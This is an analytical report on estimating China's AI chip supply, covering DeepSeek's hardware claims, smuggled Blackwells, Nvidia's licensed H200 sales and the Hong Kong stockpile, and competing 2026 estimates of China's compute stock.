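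Chip makers have more reason to exaggerate. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping that he had become less worried about chip supply and American controls, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Xi has great influence over state orders and subsidies. Fourteen months later, DeepSeek still blamed its high prices on a compute shortage and was waiting for Huawei's new systems. Huawei chips now handle substantial traffic for DeepSeek, so Ren's optimism seems to have been premature rather than simply wrong.

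Local governments can attract money by announcing large computing centres. The known problems with their figures are mostly idle machines, possible double counting, and plans that don't make sense, such as the Urumqi tender. An announced centre should therefore not be counted until there is an award notice, cooling equipment or some other sign that somebody is installing chips.

Beijing has mostly acted as if China needed few American chips. It restricted H20 imports in 2025 and has held back approval for H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Turning chips away means giving up computing power, so it is better evidence of confidence than a speech. But the restrictions may also be a bargaining tactic or a way to guarantee sales for Huawei. Tencent's complaints about GPU supply suggest that Chinese companies would have bought many more chips if they could.

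### Nvidia and the American debate

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% because investors feared that DeepSeek had matched American rivals with far fewer chips. Nvidia responded that DeepSeek had used "fully export control compliant" computing and that demand for DeepSeek's services would require more Nvidia chips, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips* (2025). These claims addressed two threats to Nvidia, stricter export controls and lower demand.

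In June 2025, an Nvidia spokesman said export controls had left the company "effectively out of the China data center market", and that only competitors such as Huawei now served it (Reuters report in Taipei Times (2025)). Nvidia later reported $4.0 billion of revenue from companies headquartered in China for the quarter to July 2025. That figure includes gaming chips and purchases for sites outside China, so the spokesman may have been right about AI chips shipped to China. But anyone who relied on his statement would have greatly underestimated how much Chinese companies were still buying from Nvidia.

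Nvidia has also called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", quoted in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is about right as a description of Nvidia's own business, since ChinaTalk's median estimate of smuggling in 2025, 312,000 H100e, would be worth only 2% to 4% of the company's annual revenue. But those chips would make up about a sixth of all the computing power ChinaTalk thinks is inside China.

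Both sides of the debate over export controls can use almost any finding about DeepSeek. IFP attributes most of DeepSeek's chips to legal sales and concludes that the rules should be stricter. Chris McGuire and Saif Khan, who both served on President Biden's National Security Council, drew the same conclusion from reports of smuggling. Khan added that smuggling showed how short of chips China was. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that selling chips to China discourages Huawei from catching up. DeepSeek's efficiency led many commentators to argue that good models don't need huge numbers of advanced chips. Gregory Allen rejected that argument in testimony to Congress in 2025, though he saw some merit in the claim that controls had failed to restrain China's AI industry.

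### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 for each of 2.788 million chip-hours. Many readers took this widely quoted figure as the cost of developing the model, although the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* explicitly excludes earlier research from it. That many chip-hours is plausible for a model of that size, so most of the error came from how others used the cost figure.

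Nvidia's internal records do little to confirm DeepSeek's reported chip-hours. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, told the Commerce Secretary that the records gave the same number, and used it to argue that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get around the purpose of the controls (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). But the phrases he quoted from the records appear word for word in DeepSeek's report, so Nvidia's staff had probably copied them.

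DeepSeek disclosed more in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on the reasoning model R1. A Reuters report carried by CTV News gives the cost as $294,000 and the hardware as 512 H800s running for 80 hours. At $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 would pay for 147,000 chip-hours, but 512 chips running for 80 hours provide only about 41,000, so the 80 hours must cover one stage of the training unless DeepSeek assumed a much higher rental price. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million for the base model.

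In the same documents, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it owned A100s, and said it had used them to prepare experiments with a smaller model. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created DeepSeek, had invested in 10,000 of them in 2021, before the controls. DeepSeek's earlier account of its hardware was therefore incomplete even about chips it held legally.

### The claim of 50,000 chips

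In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s." Fortune (2025) quotes him as adding that DeepSeek couldn't talk about the chips because of export controls. Wang gave no source, and he had described the AI race as a war the United States must win.

Patel and colleagues published the same number on January 31, but for a different mix of chips. They believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. If the other 30,000 were H20s, the total was

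10,000 + 10,000 + (30,000 × 0.15) = 24,500 H100e,

about half of what Wang's version implies. He may simply have heard "Hopper" and said "H100". Only the 10,000 H100s would point to a breach of the controls, because Nvidia could sell the H800 and H20 legally for a time.

SemiAnalysis sells the more detailed model behind these figures, so outsiders can't easily trace them further. In its public article, SemiAnalysis is confident only that DeepSeek invested more than $500 million in GPUs. At the price of complete servers, $500 million would buy about 14,000 H100s.

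Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, an American rival of DeepSeek, also repeated the claim. In an essay excerpted by AI for Less Suffering, he wrote "we can't be certain it is true" and used the figure to argue that DeepSeek was within a factor of two or three of the major American companies, which supported his view that V3 was an expected step in falling costs. He was also arguing for export controls. His essay isn't further evidence for the figure, because he was relaying someone else's report.

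DeepSeek's operations are hard to reconcile with a large fleet of H20s. In February 2025 it served its users with at most 2,224 H800s, although the H20 is better suited to that work. Later that year, SemiAnalysis itself described DeepSeek as having limited compute for inference, and noted that it let users enter less text than most major providers. DeepSeek may have reserved its other chips for research, or the H20s may have been on order.

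In June 2025 an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia to evade the controls. The official wouldn't say whether it had succeeded, and DeepSeek didn't respond. According to Asia Times, Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired" H800s. Neither side published evidence. Nvidia's reply was about the chips DeepSeek had used, so it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek held others.

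It is still unclear how many Hopper chips DeepSeek had. The public evidence supports several thousand H800s and some A100s, but there is little evidence for the claim that it had 50,000 H100s.

### The smuggled Blackwells

The later allegation has held up better. In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six unnamed people who said that DeepSeek was using several thousand Blackwell chips. They said smugglers had installed servers in countries that could buy them, then taken the servers apart and brought the pieces into China. Gizmodo reported that Nvidia called the story "far-fetched" and said it had seen no substantiation of such "phantom data centers". Three months later, American prosecutors alleged that people in the Supermicro case had used dummy servers to fool inspectors. That allegation made the story more plausible,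 but it didn't connect DeepSeek to any smuggled chips.

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and would remove technical signs that it had used American chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) notes that the official wouldn't say how the government knew. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek didn't respond. The official may have had separate intelligence, but outsiders can't tell whether this account was independent of The Information's.

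The models themselves provided stronger evidence. A model's parameters start as random numbers, and how a chip generates them depends partly on its number of processor cores. In Unemployment Labs' November 2026 report, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, Will DePue looked for traces of those starting values in published models and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. DeepSeek's V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched the related GB200 or GB300, which have 152. DePue reports that the method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed the hardware.

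DePue used to work for OpenAI, according to PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), and so might be biased against DeepSeek. That possible bias matters much less than an anonymous official's would, because anyone can download the models and repeat DePue's test.

DePue's findings make it very likely that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells. They don't show where the chips were, and DeepSeek could have rented them abroad. They also identify only the type of chip that generated the starting values, which is probably the type that did the training. DePue estimates that V4-Pro would have needed 2,000 to 2,500 of these chips (range 750 to 6,000). This fits the "several thousand" in The Information's report, but DePue calculated it from the model's size and an assumed training time, so it isn't a count of DeepSeek's chips. The method also can't settle the older dispute over H100s,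 because the H800, H100 and H200 leave the same pattern.

### Correcting for bias

Statements that carry legal liability deserve more weight than remarks to the press. Nvidia could face lawsuits over false accounts, and Ting-Wei Sun exposed himself to prison by pleading guilty in the Supermicro case. Liability discourages false statements, but it doesn't stop a company from making narrow or vague ones, such as Nvidia's statement that licensed H200s made up "less than 1%" of its data centre revenue.

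An admission is also useful evidence if it really hurts the speaker's interests. Huang's testimony about smuggling hurt Nvidia's case for looser controls. DeepSeek's admission that it owned A100s did it little harm, since High-Flyer had invested in them before the controls. When DeepSeek complained of a computing shortage, it admitted a weakness but also gave customers an excuse for high prices.

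When no source can be trusted, claims about compute can still be checked against physical limits. The claimed chip-hours must be enough to train the model, a building's cooling must be able to support the chips said to be inside it, and a buyer can't have more Blackwells than Nvidia has made. These checks can catch an impossible claim, but they rarely show which of two plausible claims is true. For example, DeepSeek could have trained V3 with 2,048 H800s whether it owned 5,000 chips or 50,000.

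Any remaining correction is a judgement, and an analyst should state it openly. Nick Corvino did so in ChinaTalk's estimate of how much computing China's AI industry needs. For the training part, Corvino started from V3's chip-hours and multiplied them by 1.5 because Chinese developers have strong incentives to disclose as little as possible. Low figures make them look efficient and hide their need for chips from export control officials.

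Those incentives suggest the direction of the error, but they don't explain why the factor should be 1.5. The factor can't account for experiments and failed runs, because Corvino adds those separately. It looks too high for V3, since normal utilisation leaves room for only about 10% more hours in the final run. A higher figure might be reasonable for other Chinese developers if they train less efficiently than DeepSeek, but it would then correct for lower efficiency rather than dishonesty.

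The factor changes the result only modestly. Corvino estimates that China needs 128,000 H100e for training. Dividing by 1.5 to remove the factor would reduce this to about 85,000. Corvino assumes that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, so removing those 43,000 would lower the total of 2.8 million H100e by about 213,000, or 8%. Assuming 22% instead of 20% would lower it by about the same amount. The true effect of removing the factor may be smaller, because some of the training estimate may not depend on V3. Readers can make this comparison only because Corvino published the factor. Giving the total with and without it would be even better.

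### Hidden and invented inflows

A constant bias in what developers disclose wouldn't hide a sudden inflow, but a change in their incentives could hide one or create the false appearance of one. Suppose Chinese developers hold 600,000 restricted chips and disclose half of them. If the United States then legalised those chips and developers began to report them all, the reported total would rise by 300,000 although no new chips had arrived. The November 2026 rule on remote access could have the opposite effect, because developers that rent chips abroad now have more reason to hide them.

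A developer could conceal a real inflow by publishing models as modest as V4-Pro. Now that DePue has published the fingerprinting method, a developer could also generate a model's starting values on an old chip and train it on new ones. Conversely, a company could start a model on a few rented Blackwells, train it on older chips, and appear to have a large Blackwell cluster.

If observers miss a real inflow, governments may leave a smuggling route open and be surprised by the models that follow. If they report one that never happened, governments may tighten controls for no reason, rival developers may rush their own work, and people may ignore the next warning. Observers can weigh the two errors with a simple rule. They should act when the probability of a real inflow is greater than

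cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed inflow).

If missing an inflow would be four times as bad as a false alarm, action is justified once the probability of an inflow exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. The threshold depends on the action. Checking dealers' prices or buying a satellite image costs little, so a weak rumour can justify it. Publicly accusing a company or imposing sanctions requires much stronger evidence.

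## The licensed H200 sales of 2026 as a test

Published figures for Nvidia's 2026 sales of H200s to China run from 40,000 chips to 600,000, and the licences may have allowed a million. These sales should have been much easier to count than smuggled chips, because the US government had licensed them, Nvidia had to report the revenue, and the buyers were well-known companies. Much of the spread comes from counting chips at different stages of a sale.

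### From licence to halt

American officials began to review H200 licences case by case in January. In February Nvidia received a licence to ship small amounts to specific Chinese customers. By May, the US government had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Each purchase also needed approval from China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, which held up nearly all of them.

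In mid-July an American trade official told a congressional hearing that only a very small quantity of H200s had shipped under the licences. On July 15, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers had licences but deliveries were negligible. Beijing was starting to relent, however. According to AsiaOne, The Information reported that month that Chinese officials had told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips.

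The first sizeable deliveries became public on August 19, when Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. On November 5, Reuters reported that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to enter the mainland.

On November 16 the United States issued new export rules, presumably the remote-access rule that took effect three days later. On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 25 and was "no longer shipping" them. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

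Politics may have influenced Nvidia's decision to stop the sales. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of Nvidia's business in China, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. But Nvidia also had commercial reasons. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress told investors that the Hopper shipments were less profitable than the company's other sales, and that Nvidia couldn't make enough chips to meet demand elsewhere. Nvidia also had little reason to send more H200s if hundreds of thousands were already stuck in Hong Kong.

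The halt doesn't stop those chips from entering the mainland. American export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so chips that reached the city lawfully already had an American licence. If Beijing approved them all, the inflow would be twice the 300,000 chips an observer might be watching for, even if Nvidia never shipped another H200.

### Licensed, sold, stored and installed

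The best figure for each stage of the process is:

| Stage | H200s | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed | Up to 1 million | Ten buyers, with up to 100,000 each |
| Ordered | No reliable total | Nvidia reportedly held about 500,000 in August, built largely for Chinese customers |
| Sold | About 94,000 in the quarter to October, and at most 35,000 in the quarter before | Nvidia's revenue, at $25,600 a chip |
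| Held in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Two unnamed people who spoke to Reuters |
| Admitted to the mainland | About 40,000 | Grunewald's estimate |
| Installed on the mainland | Unknown, probably no more than 40,000 | Number admitted |

The licensed total is only a rough ceiling. The Financial Times put each company's allowance at "up to" 100,000, so some may have had less, and Li's report suggests there were more than ten buyers by July.

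The estimate of 40,000 admitted chips is plausible but rests on few sources. It would fit four companies receiving 10,000 each. One Reuters source said that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, and the Financial Times had two sources for ByteDance and Tencent. The two outlets' sources could overlap. Three people also told Reuters that small quantities had travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes, but AsiaOne gives no number for those.

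Nobody has published a count of installed chips. The servers for a delivery of 10,000 H200s need about 13 MW and could fit inside an existing data centre without any change visible in satellite images. Chinese regulators had been steering buyers towards using their chips in Hong Kong, but 600,000 H200s would need about 760 MW, more than four times the power of the three running AI buildings at Horinger. Tom's Hardware reports that the city can't supply enough power, so nearly all of the chips in Hong Kong must still be in storage.

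### Why $2.4 billion can't buy 600,000 chips

If Nvidia's $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost $4,000, less than a sixth of the usual price. Nvidia doesn't publish that price, so the table below uses four possible prices. The lowest is the figure reported for ByteDance's budget, and the highest is one-eighth of the price of a complete eight-chip server. For the quarter to July, Nvidia disclosed only that licensed H200 sales were less than 1% of its $89 billion data centre revenue, so the figures in the third column are maximums.

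| Price per H200 | Sold, quarter to October | Most it could have sold, quarter to July | Most in both quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 120,000 | 45,000 | 165,000 |
| $25,600 | 94,000 | 35,000 | 129,000 |
| $30,000 | 80,000 | 30,000 | 110,000 |
| $35,400 | 68,000 | 25,000 | 93,000 |

The 25% American tariff adds some uncertainty. If the $20,000 price excludes it and Nvidia passes it on in full, the buyer pays $25,000, close to the figure in the second row.

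Earlier sales can't explain the gap. Nvidia had earned nothing from licensed H200s when it published its annual report in February, and the official's mid-July testimony covered everything shipped until then. The testimony also suggests that the real figure for the quarter to July was well below the maximum, because less than two weeks of the quarter remained.

About 640,000 H200s had supposedly reached Hong Kong or the mainland by early November. Nvidia's sales account for at most 129,000 of them at $25,600 each, leaving 511,000 unexplained. If Nvidia had sold those chips between October 25, when the quarter closed, and November 5, when Reuters published its report, they would have brought in about $13 billion, but Kress said that the forecast for the current quarter included no licensed Hopper sales.

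Sales through partners such as Lenovo don't solve the problem either. Nvidia normally records revenue when it sells a chip to a server maker, even if the server maker hasn't found a buyer, so chips in a partner's warehouse should already be in Nvidia's figures. Some could be missing if Nvidia classed them as sales to another country. In August it described its H200 shipments as going to "customers based in China", which might leave out a Taiwanese manufacturer building servers for Alibaba. But if Nvidia had left out $13 billion of such sales, its statements to investors about China would have been seriously misleading.

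The most likely explanation is that Nvidia still owns most of the chips. A company records a sale when the buyer takes control of the goods, which can be long after they leave the factory. In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, almost exactly the number missing from its sales.

The match is inexact. Nvidia presumably supplied many of the 94,000 chips it sold in the quarter to October from that stock. If all of them came from it, about 406,000 would have been left, and roughly 100,000 chips would still be unexplained. Nvidia may have made more, or the difference may come from rounding, since "about 500,000" and "about 600,000" are both approximate. Tom's Hardware also doesn't specify where Nvidia kept the chips, and some could have been in Taiwan.

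Nvidia's balance sheet can't settle the question. The company had $32 billion of inventory, valued at cost, at the end of July. With a gross margin of 75%, its products cost it about a quarter of their selling price, so 500,000 H200s would account for roughly $3.2 billion, a tenth of the total. Nvidia attributed the growth in its inventory to preparations for Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips, and didn't give a figure for H200s.

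Reuters' two sources may also have been wrong. They might have counted allowances as chips, since six companies allowed 100,000 chips each would also total 600,000. Or they might have confused chips with servers. If each H200 cost $25,600, Nvidia's customers had bought between 54,000 and 89,000 more than had reached the mainland. If 75,000 chips were in Hong Kong and a source mistook each one for an eight-chip server, the total would be 600,000 chips. There is no evidence of either mistake, and the earlier report of 500,000 unsold chips makes it more believable that several hundred thousand were stockpiled, but the two reports may share a source.

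### What trade records could settle

Because licensed H200s travel from Taiwan to China through the United States, where importers pay the 25% tariff, they should appear in American imports from Taiwan and again in American re-exports, which are exports of foreign goods that have not been substantially changed. The competing explanations for the stockpile predict very different amounts:

| Record | If 640,000 chips took this route | If only 129,000 did |
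|---|---|---|
| US imports and re-exports | $16.4 billion | $3.3 billion |
| US tariff payments | $4.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Goods that stayed in Hong Kong | $15.4 billion | $2.3 billion |

Reuters based its account of the stockpile on unnamed people and cited no customs data. The American figures would be a useful check because these chips are subject to a tariff, while most chips and computers have entered the United States with little or none. A customs code with a sudden rise in both duties and re-exports to Hong Kong would be a promising place to look.

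The quantities would be more useful than the values, because chips imported by one part of Nvidia from another may be declared at well below their final selling price. If Nvidia declared its H200s at a quarter of that price, 640,000 of them would appear as $4.1 billion of imports, not far from the $3.3 billion expected for 129,000 at full price.

Hong Kong's trade statistics don't show what is in its warehouses, so an analyst would have to subtract re-exports from imports and see whether the difference had grown by billions of dollars, a large amount even for a trading hub. But if the chips were officially in transit to the mainland, Hong Kong might not have counted them as imports.

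American records showing only about 129,000 H200s leaving for Hong Kong would be strong evidence against the reported stockpile. The remaining chips might still be in Taiwan, might never have existed, or might have reached Hong Kong by a route other than the licensed one. Records showing 640,000 would make it very likely that Nvidia had stored unsold chips in Hong Kong.

If Beijing opened the border, the chips would next appear in Chinese import data, listed under Taiwan, where they were made. Hong Kong's re-exports to the mainland should rise at the same time, which would help distinguish the stockpile from new shipments. Nvidia's revenue table might not show chips that Chinese companies had already bought, but Nvidia would report new sales for any it still owned.

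### The order that a watch on H200s would miss

Reuters reported in October that, while the H200s were waiting, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had placed a much larger order for more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful than the H200 and comply with American export rules. At list prices, the order was worth over $35 billion (about $11,700 a card), more than 14 times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to October. Large customers may pay less than the list price.

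AsiaOne doesn't give the card's speed. If each card provided a tenth of an H100's peak arithmetic, 3 million would equal 300,000 H100e, as much as an inflow of 300,000 H200s. If each matched the H20, the total would be 450,000 H100e, over ten times what the H200s admitted to the mainland provide. The cards are probably much less useful for training a large model, because graphics cards usually have slower links to one another than Nvidia's data centre chips, but they could still do a great deal of inference.

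It is unclear how many of the ordered cards have arrived or how many will go to sites outside China, so the order can't be counted as an inflow. Beijing may object to these cards too. The Information reported that Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for inference, the work the graphics cards suit best.

The order is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's public statements. Huang had told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, and the company assumes no data centre computing revenue from China in its forecasts. Nvidia may class the cards as graphics products even when a customer installs them in a data centre, or it may have left them out of its forecasts because it can't be sure of delivering them. Either way, anyone relying on the forecasts would not have expected a $35 billion order.

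In customs data the cards could be lost among gaming cards, unless an analyst noticed a rise in the average value.

### Which evidence was first, and which was most exact

Reporters had the news first at almost every step. Within weeks, the Financial Times reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Nvidia confirmed a week later that some H200s had shipped, but its disclosure covered only sales up to July 26, and investors had to wait until November 17 to learn about the following three months. Reporters also provided the only figures for chips entering the mainland and for the Hong Kong stockpile, although those figures came from a handful of unnamed people.

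Nvidia's $2.4 billion was the most exact figure. Nvidia was legally liable for its accuracy, and it covered a definite period. Even without knowing the price, an analyst can be fairly confident that it represents between 68,000 and 120,000 chips. But it was easy to overlook, at only 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. It also measured only sales, and more than half of the chips sold may still have been outside the mainland.

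Nvidia's forecasts were a poor guide to its H200 sales in China. In May Nvidia assumed no revenue from data centre computing in China for the quarter to July, but it shipped some H200s. In August it made the same assumption for the next quarter, then sold $2.4 billion of them. It is easy for Nvidia to be cautious about China, since it can "lose a market the size of China and grow", as TNW (2026) put it. November's forecast, which was also zero, deserves more weight only because Kress also said that shipments had stopped.

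Counting licences would have been an even worse guide, because at most about 4% of the chips that Washington may have licensed had entered the mainland by November. Tencent's capital spending was also misleading, because it rose sharply for other reasons. Dealers' prices were a better guide. They were still high in October, which was consistent with only a few chips getting through. Public tenders revealed two more cards at a university, and neither satellite images nor released models could have revealed 40,000 chips spread among several companies within a few months.

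A smuggled inflow would be harder to detect because the two most useful sources would be weaker. Nvidia wouldn't report a separate figure for smuggled chips, and people at Chinese companies would risk more by talking to reporters. Even with licensed chips, outsiders can't tell whether Hong Kong holds 600,000 H200s or far fewer.

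## How published estimates of China's compute have held up

The Hong Kong stockpile involves one chip model and a few well-known buyers. Estimating China's whole compute stock means adding up every kind of AI chip from every source, including sources that hide their sales. Three such estimates appeared in April 2026, and two were more than two and a half times as large as the third.

The two larger estimates come from ChinaTalk. Aqib Zakaria counted chips by source, and Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China would need for its AI work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the smallest estimate, that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is a little over 1 million H100e if the world had about 20 million. The table adds the Chinese government's total for comparison.

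| Estimate | Published | Chips counted | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply count | April 2026 | Bought legally, smuggled, made in China or rented abroad | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |
| Demand estimate | April 2026 | All the chips China would need for its AI work | 2.8 million | 1.9–5.6 million |
| Ownership share | April 2026 | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips sold to Chinese companies | Just over 1 million | Not given |
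| Official total | January 2026 | Computing centres in China | 1.6 million | Not given |

The range for the supply count is a 90% interval, but the range for the demand estimate shows only how the estimate changes when Corvino varies one assumption.

### Most of the disagreement is about scope

Zakaria's total has four parts:

| Source of chips | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
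| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Sum | 2,842,000 | 1,749,000–4,815,000 |

Epoch AI's and Zakaria's estimates almost agree once they cover the same chips. Epoch AI's ownership share excludes rented and smuggled chips, and Huawei is the only Chinese maker it covers. Subtracting rented chips from Zakaria's total leaves 1.82 million H100e. Subtracting smuggled chips as well leaves 1.36 million, and then subtracting chips from the smaller Chinese makers leaves 1.16 million, or 5.8% of the world's 20 million.

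Zakaria took the figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips from Epoch AI's data, so that agreement isn't independent confirmation. The official Chinese total is a better check because officials didn't get it from American think tanks. It equals about 1.6 million H100e, 11% less than Zakaria's 1.82 million for chips inside China. But nobody outside the government knows how many smuggled chips it includes or how many centres it counts twice.

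Zakaria is most confident in his figure for legal purchases, but even that may be too low. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters report on IDC data, says Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million AI cards in China in 2025. Nvidia sold only about 400,000 H20s in the quarter to April 2025 and very few afterwards. Some of the other cards may have been H20s sold in 2024, but many were presumably weaker models that Zakaria doesn't list. If there were 1.5 million of those, each with a tenth of an H100's speed, they would add 150,000 H100e, a third of his figure for legal purchases.

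His interval for the total, however, is probably too wide. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, so the total would reach either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If the four errors were independent, some would cancel, and the interval would be roughly 2.2 million to 4.0 million. The errors aren't fully independent, though. For example, the chips in a server that a broker secretly moved from Malaysia to China may be counted as both smuggled and rented.

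### Estimating the stock from demand

Corvino's demand-side analysis has four steps:

1. Estimate how much computing it takes to run AI models for all of China's users. Corvino's total is 237,000 H100e running without a break.
2. Divide by 55%, because chips that serve users are often idle at night or between requests. This gives 431,000 H100e.
3. Add the chips used for training. Corvino estimates that training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year and that each training chip does 2,336 hours of work a year, which gives 128,000 H100e.
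4. Divide the sum, about 558,000 H100e, by the share of all China's chips that are in use.

The first step involves a lot of guesswork. The largest item is business use, at 50,000 H100e. Corvino got this figure by estimating American business use and assuming that China's is 40% as large. Surveillance, military and industrial systems account for another 45,000, the figure he is least confident in. About 300 million casual chatbot users need only 1,000.

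The last step matters far more, because it multiplies everything before it by five:

| Share of all chips in use | Total stock, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million |
| 15% | 3.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million |
| 25% | 2.2 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million |

Corvino uses 20% but considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. He warns that each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100e, which is the average over that range. Going from 10% to 11% lowers the total by about 500,000, while a one-point change near 20% changes it by about 140,000.

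The method also seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of chips in use at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests or the next training run. The average number in use at any moment is 237,000 plus about 34,000 for training (298 million hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing that sum by 20% gives 1.4 million H100e, half the published total.

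Corvino could avoid this problem by defining the 20% as the share of chips in service, whether busy or idle. But then four-fifths of China's chips would be in transit, in storage or otherwise not yet in service. That is hard to believe when Tencent says it can't get enough GPUs. Also, about a third of the chips in Zakaria's total are rented, and companies rarely pay rent for chips they don't use.

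### Is the match real confirmation?

Zakaria and Corvino didn't compare totals until both had finished, so neither could have adjusted his answer to fit the other's. Their totals could still have matched by luck. If Corvino had picked a share at random from the range he considered plausible, he would have had a one-in-five chance of coming within 10% of Zakaria's total, since any share between 18% and 22% would have put him that close.

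Corvino's demand estimate also couldn't have contradicted Zakaria's supply count, whatever total Zakaria had reached, because shares from 12% to 31% cover his whole 90% interval.

The two totals may not describe the same chips. Corvino's 20% applies to chips that China has purchased, but over a million of Zakaria's H100e are rented. Without them, the supply count is 1.8 million, and the demand estimate exceeds it by more than 50%. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong, with errors that cancel out. The match is at most weak evidence for a total of 2.8 million.

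Corvino also modelled how large the stock might be at the end of 2026. If the chips that serve users doubled, China would need about 5 million H100e in all. If they grew fivefold, in line with recent growth in AI use worldwide, it would need 11 million. The official total rose by 63% in the first nine months of 2026, close to the pace of the doubling scenario.

### Forecasts of H200 imports

Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents of computing power in 2026, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of it to come from legally imported H200s, 25% from Huawei's chips, and the rest from smuggling and Huawei chips made secretly abroad.

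The forecast's equivalent in H200s depends on how a B300's speed is measured. A B300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, and it is even faster with 4-bit numbers. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) takes the 4-bit speed into account in its own B300-equivalents, each worth about 3.8 H100s. Grunewald's 60% would be 480,000 H200s at the lower rate and 730,000 at the higher one.

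| Outcome by early November 2026 | H200s | Share of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Entered the mainland | 40,000 | 5–8% |
| Sold by Nvidia, at most | 129,000 | 18–27% |
| Entered the mainland or reportedly waiting in Hong Kong | 640,000 | 88–133% |

Grunewald's estimate was about right if the reported stockpile exists and counts as acquired, but far too high if only chips in mainland China count. Nvidia seems to have made roughly as many H200s for China as he expected, but Beijing refused to let most of them in. Beijing could still admit the stockpile before the end of the year.

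His total may still turn out to be about right. He expected 200,000 to 300,000 H100e from Huawei, but Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 in 2026. Adding the 40,000 H200s gives 920,000 H100e before any smuggling, which is within his forecast of 800,000 to 1.2 million for all sources. The shortfall in H200s and the excess from Huawei roughly cancel out, so the total alone would make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

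IFP also misjudged Beijing. In October 2025 it expected China's restrictions on Nvidia imports to be brief or to shrink, as long as Beijing wanted to avoid falling further behind. A year later, Beijing was still blocking large shipments. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) did better, calling H200 shipments into China highly uncertain on August 10 despite reports that Beijing might relax its limits. The first deliveries of more than a token size became public nine days later, but they were still small.

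### Forecasts of Huawei's output

Forecasts for Huawei have mostly been too low:

| Forecast or estimate | Year covered | Huawei AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 2025 | 200,000 at most |
| Huawei's reported target, July 2025 | 2025 | 400,000 |
| Range of analysts' estimates, October 2025 | 2025 | 200,000–730,000 |
| IDC's count of shipments | 2025 | 812,000 |
| Range of analysts' estimates, October 2025 | 2026 | 310,000–800,000 |
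| US officials, December 2025 | 2026 | "A few million" |
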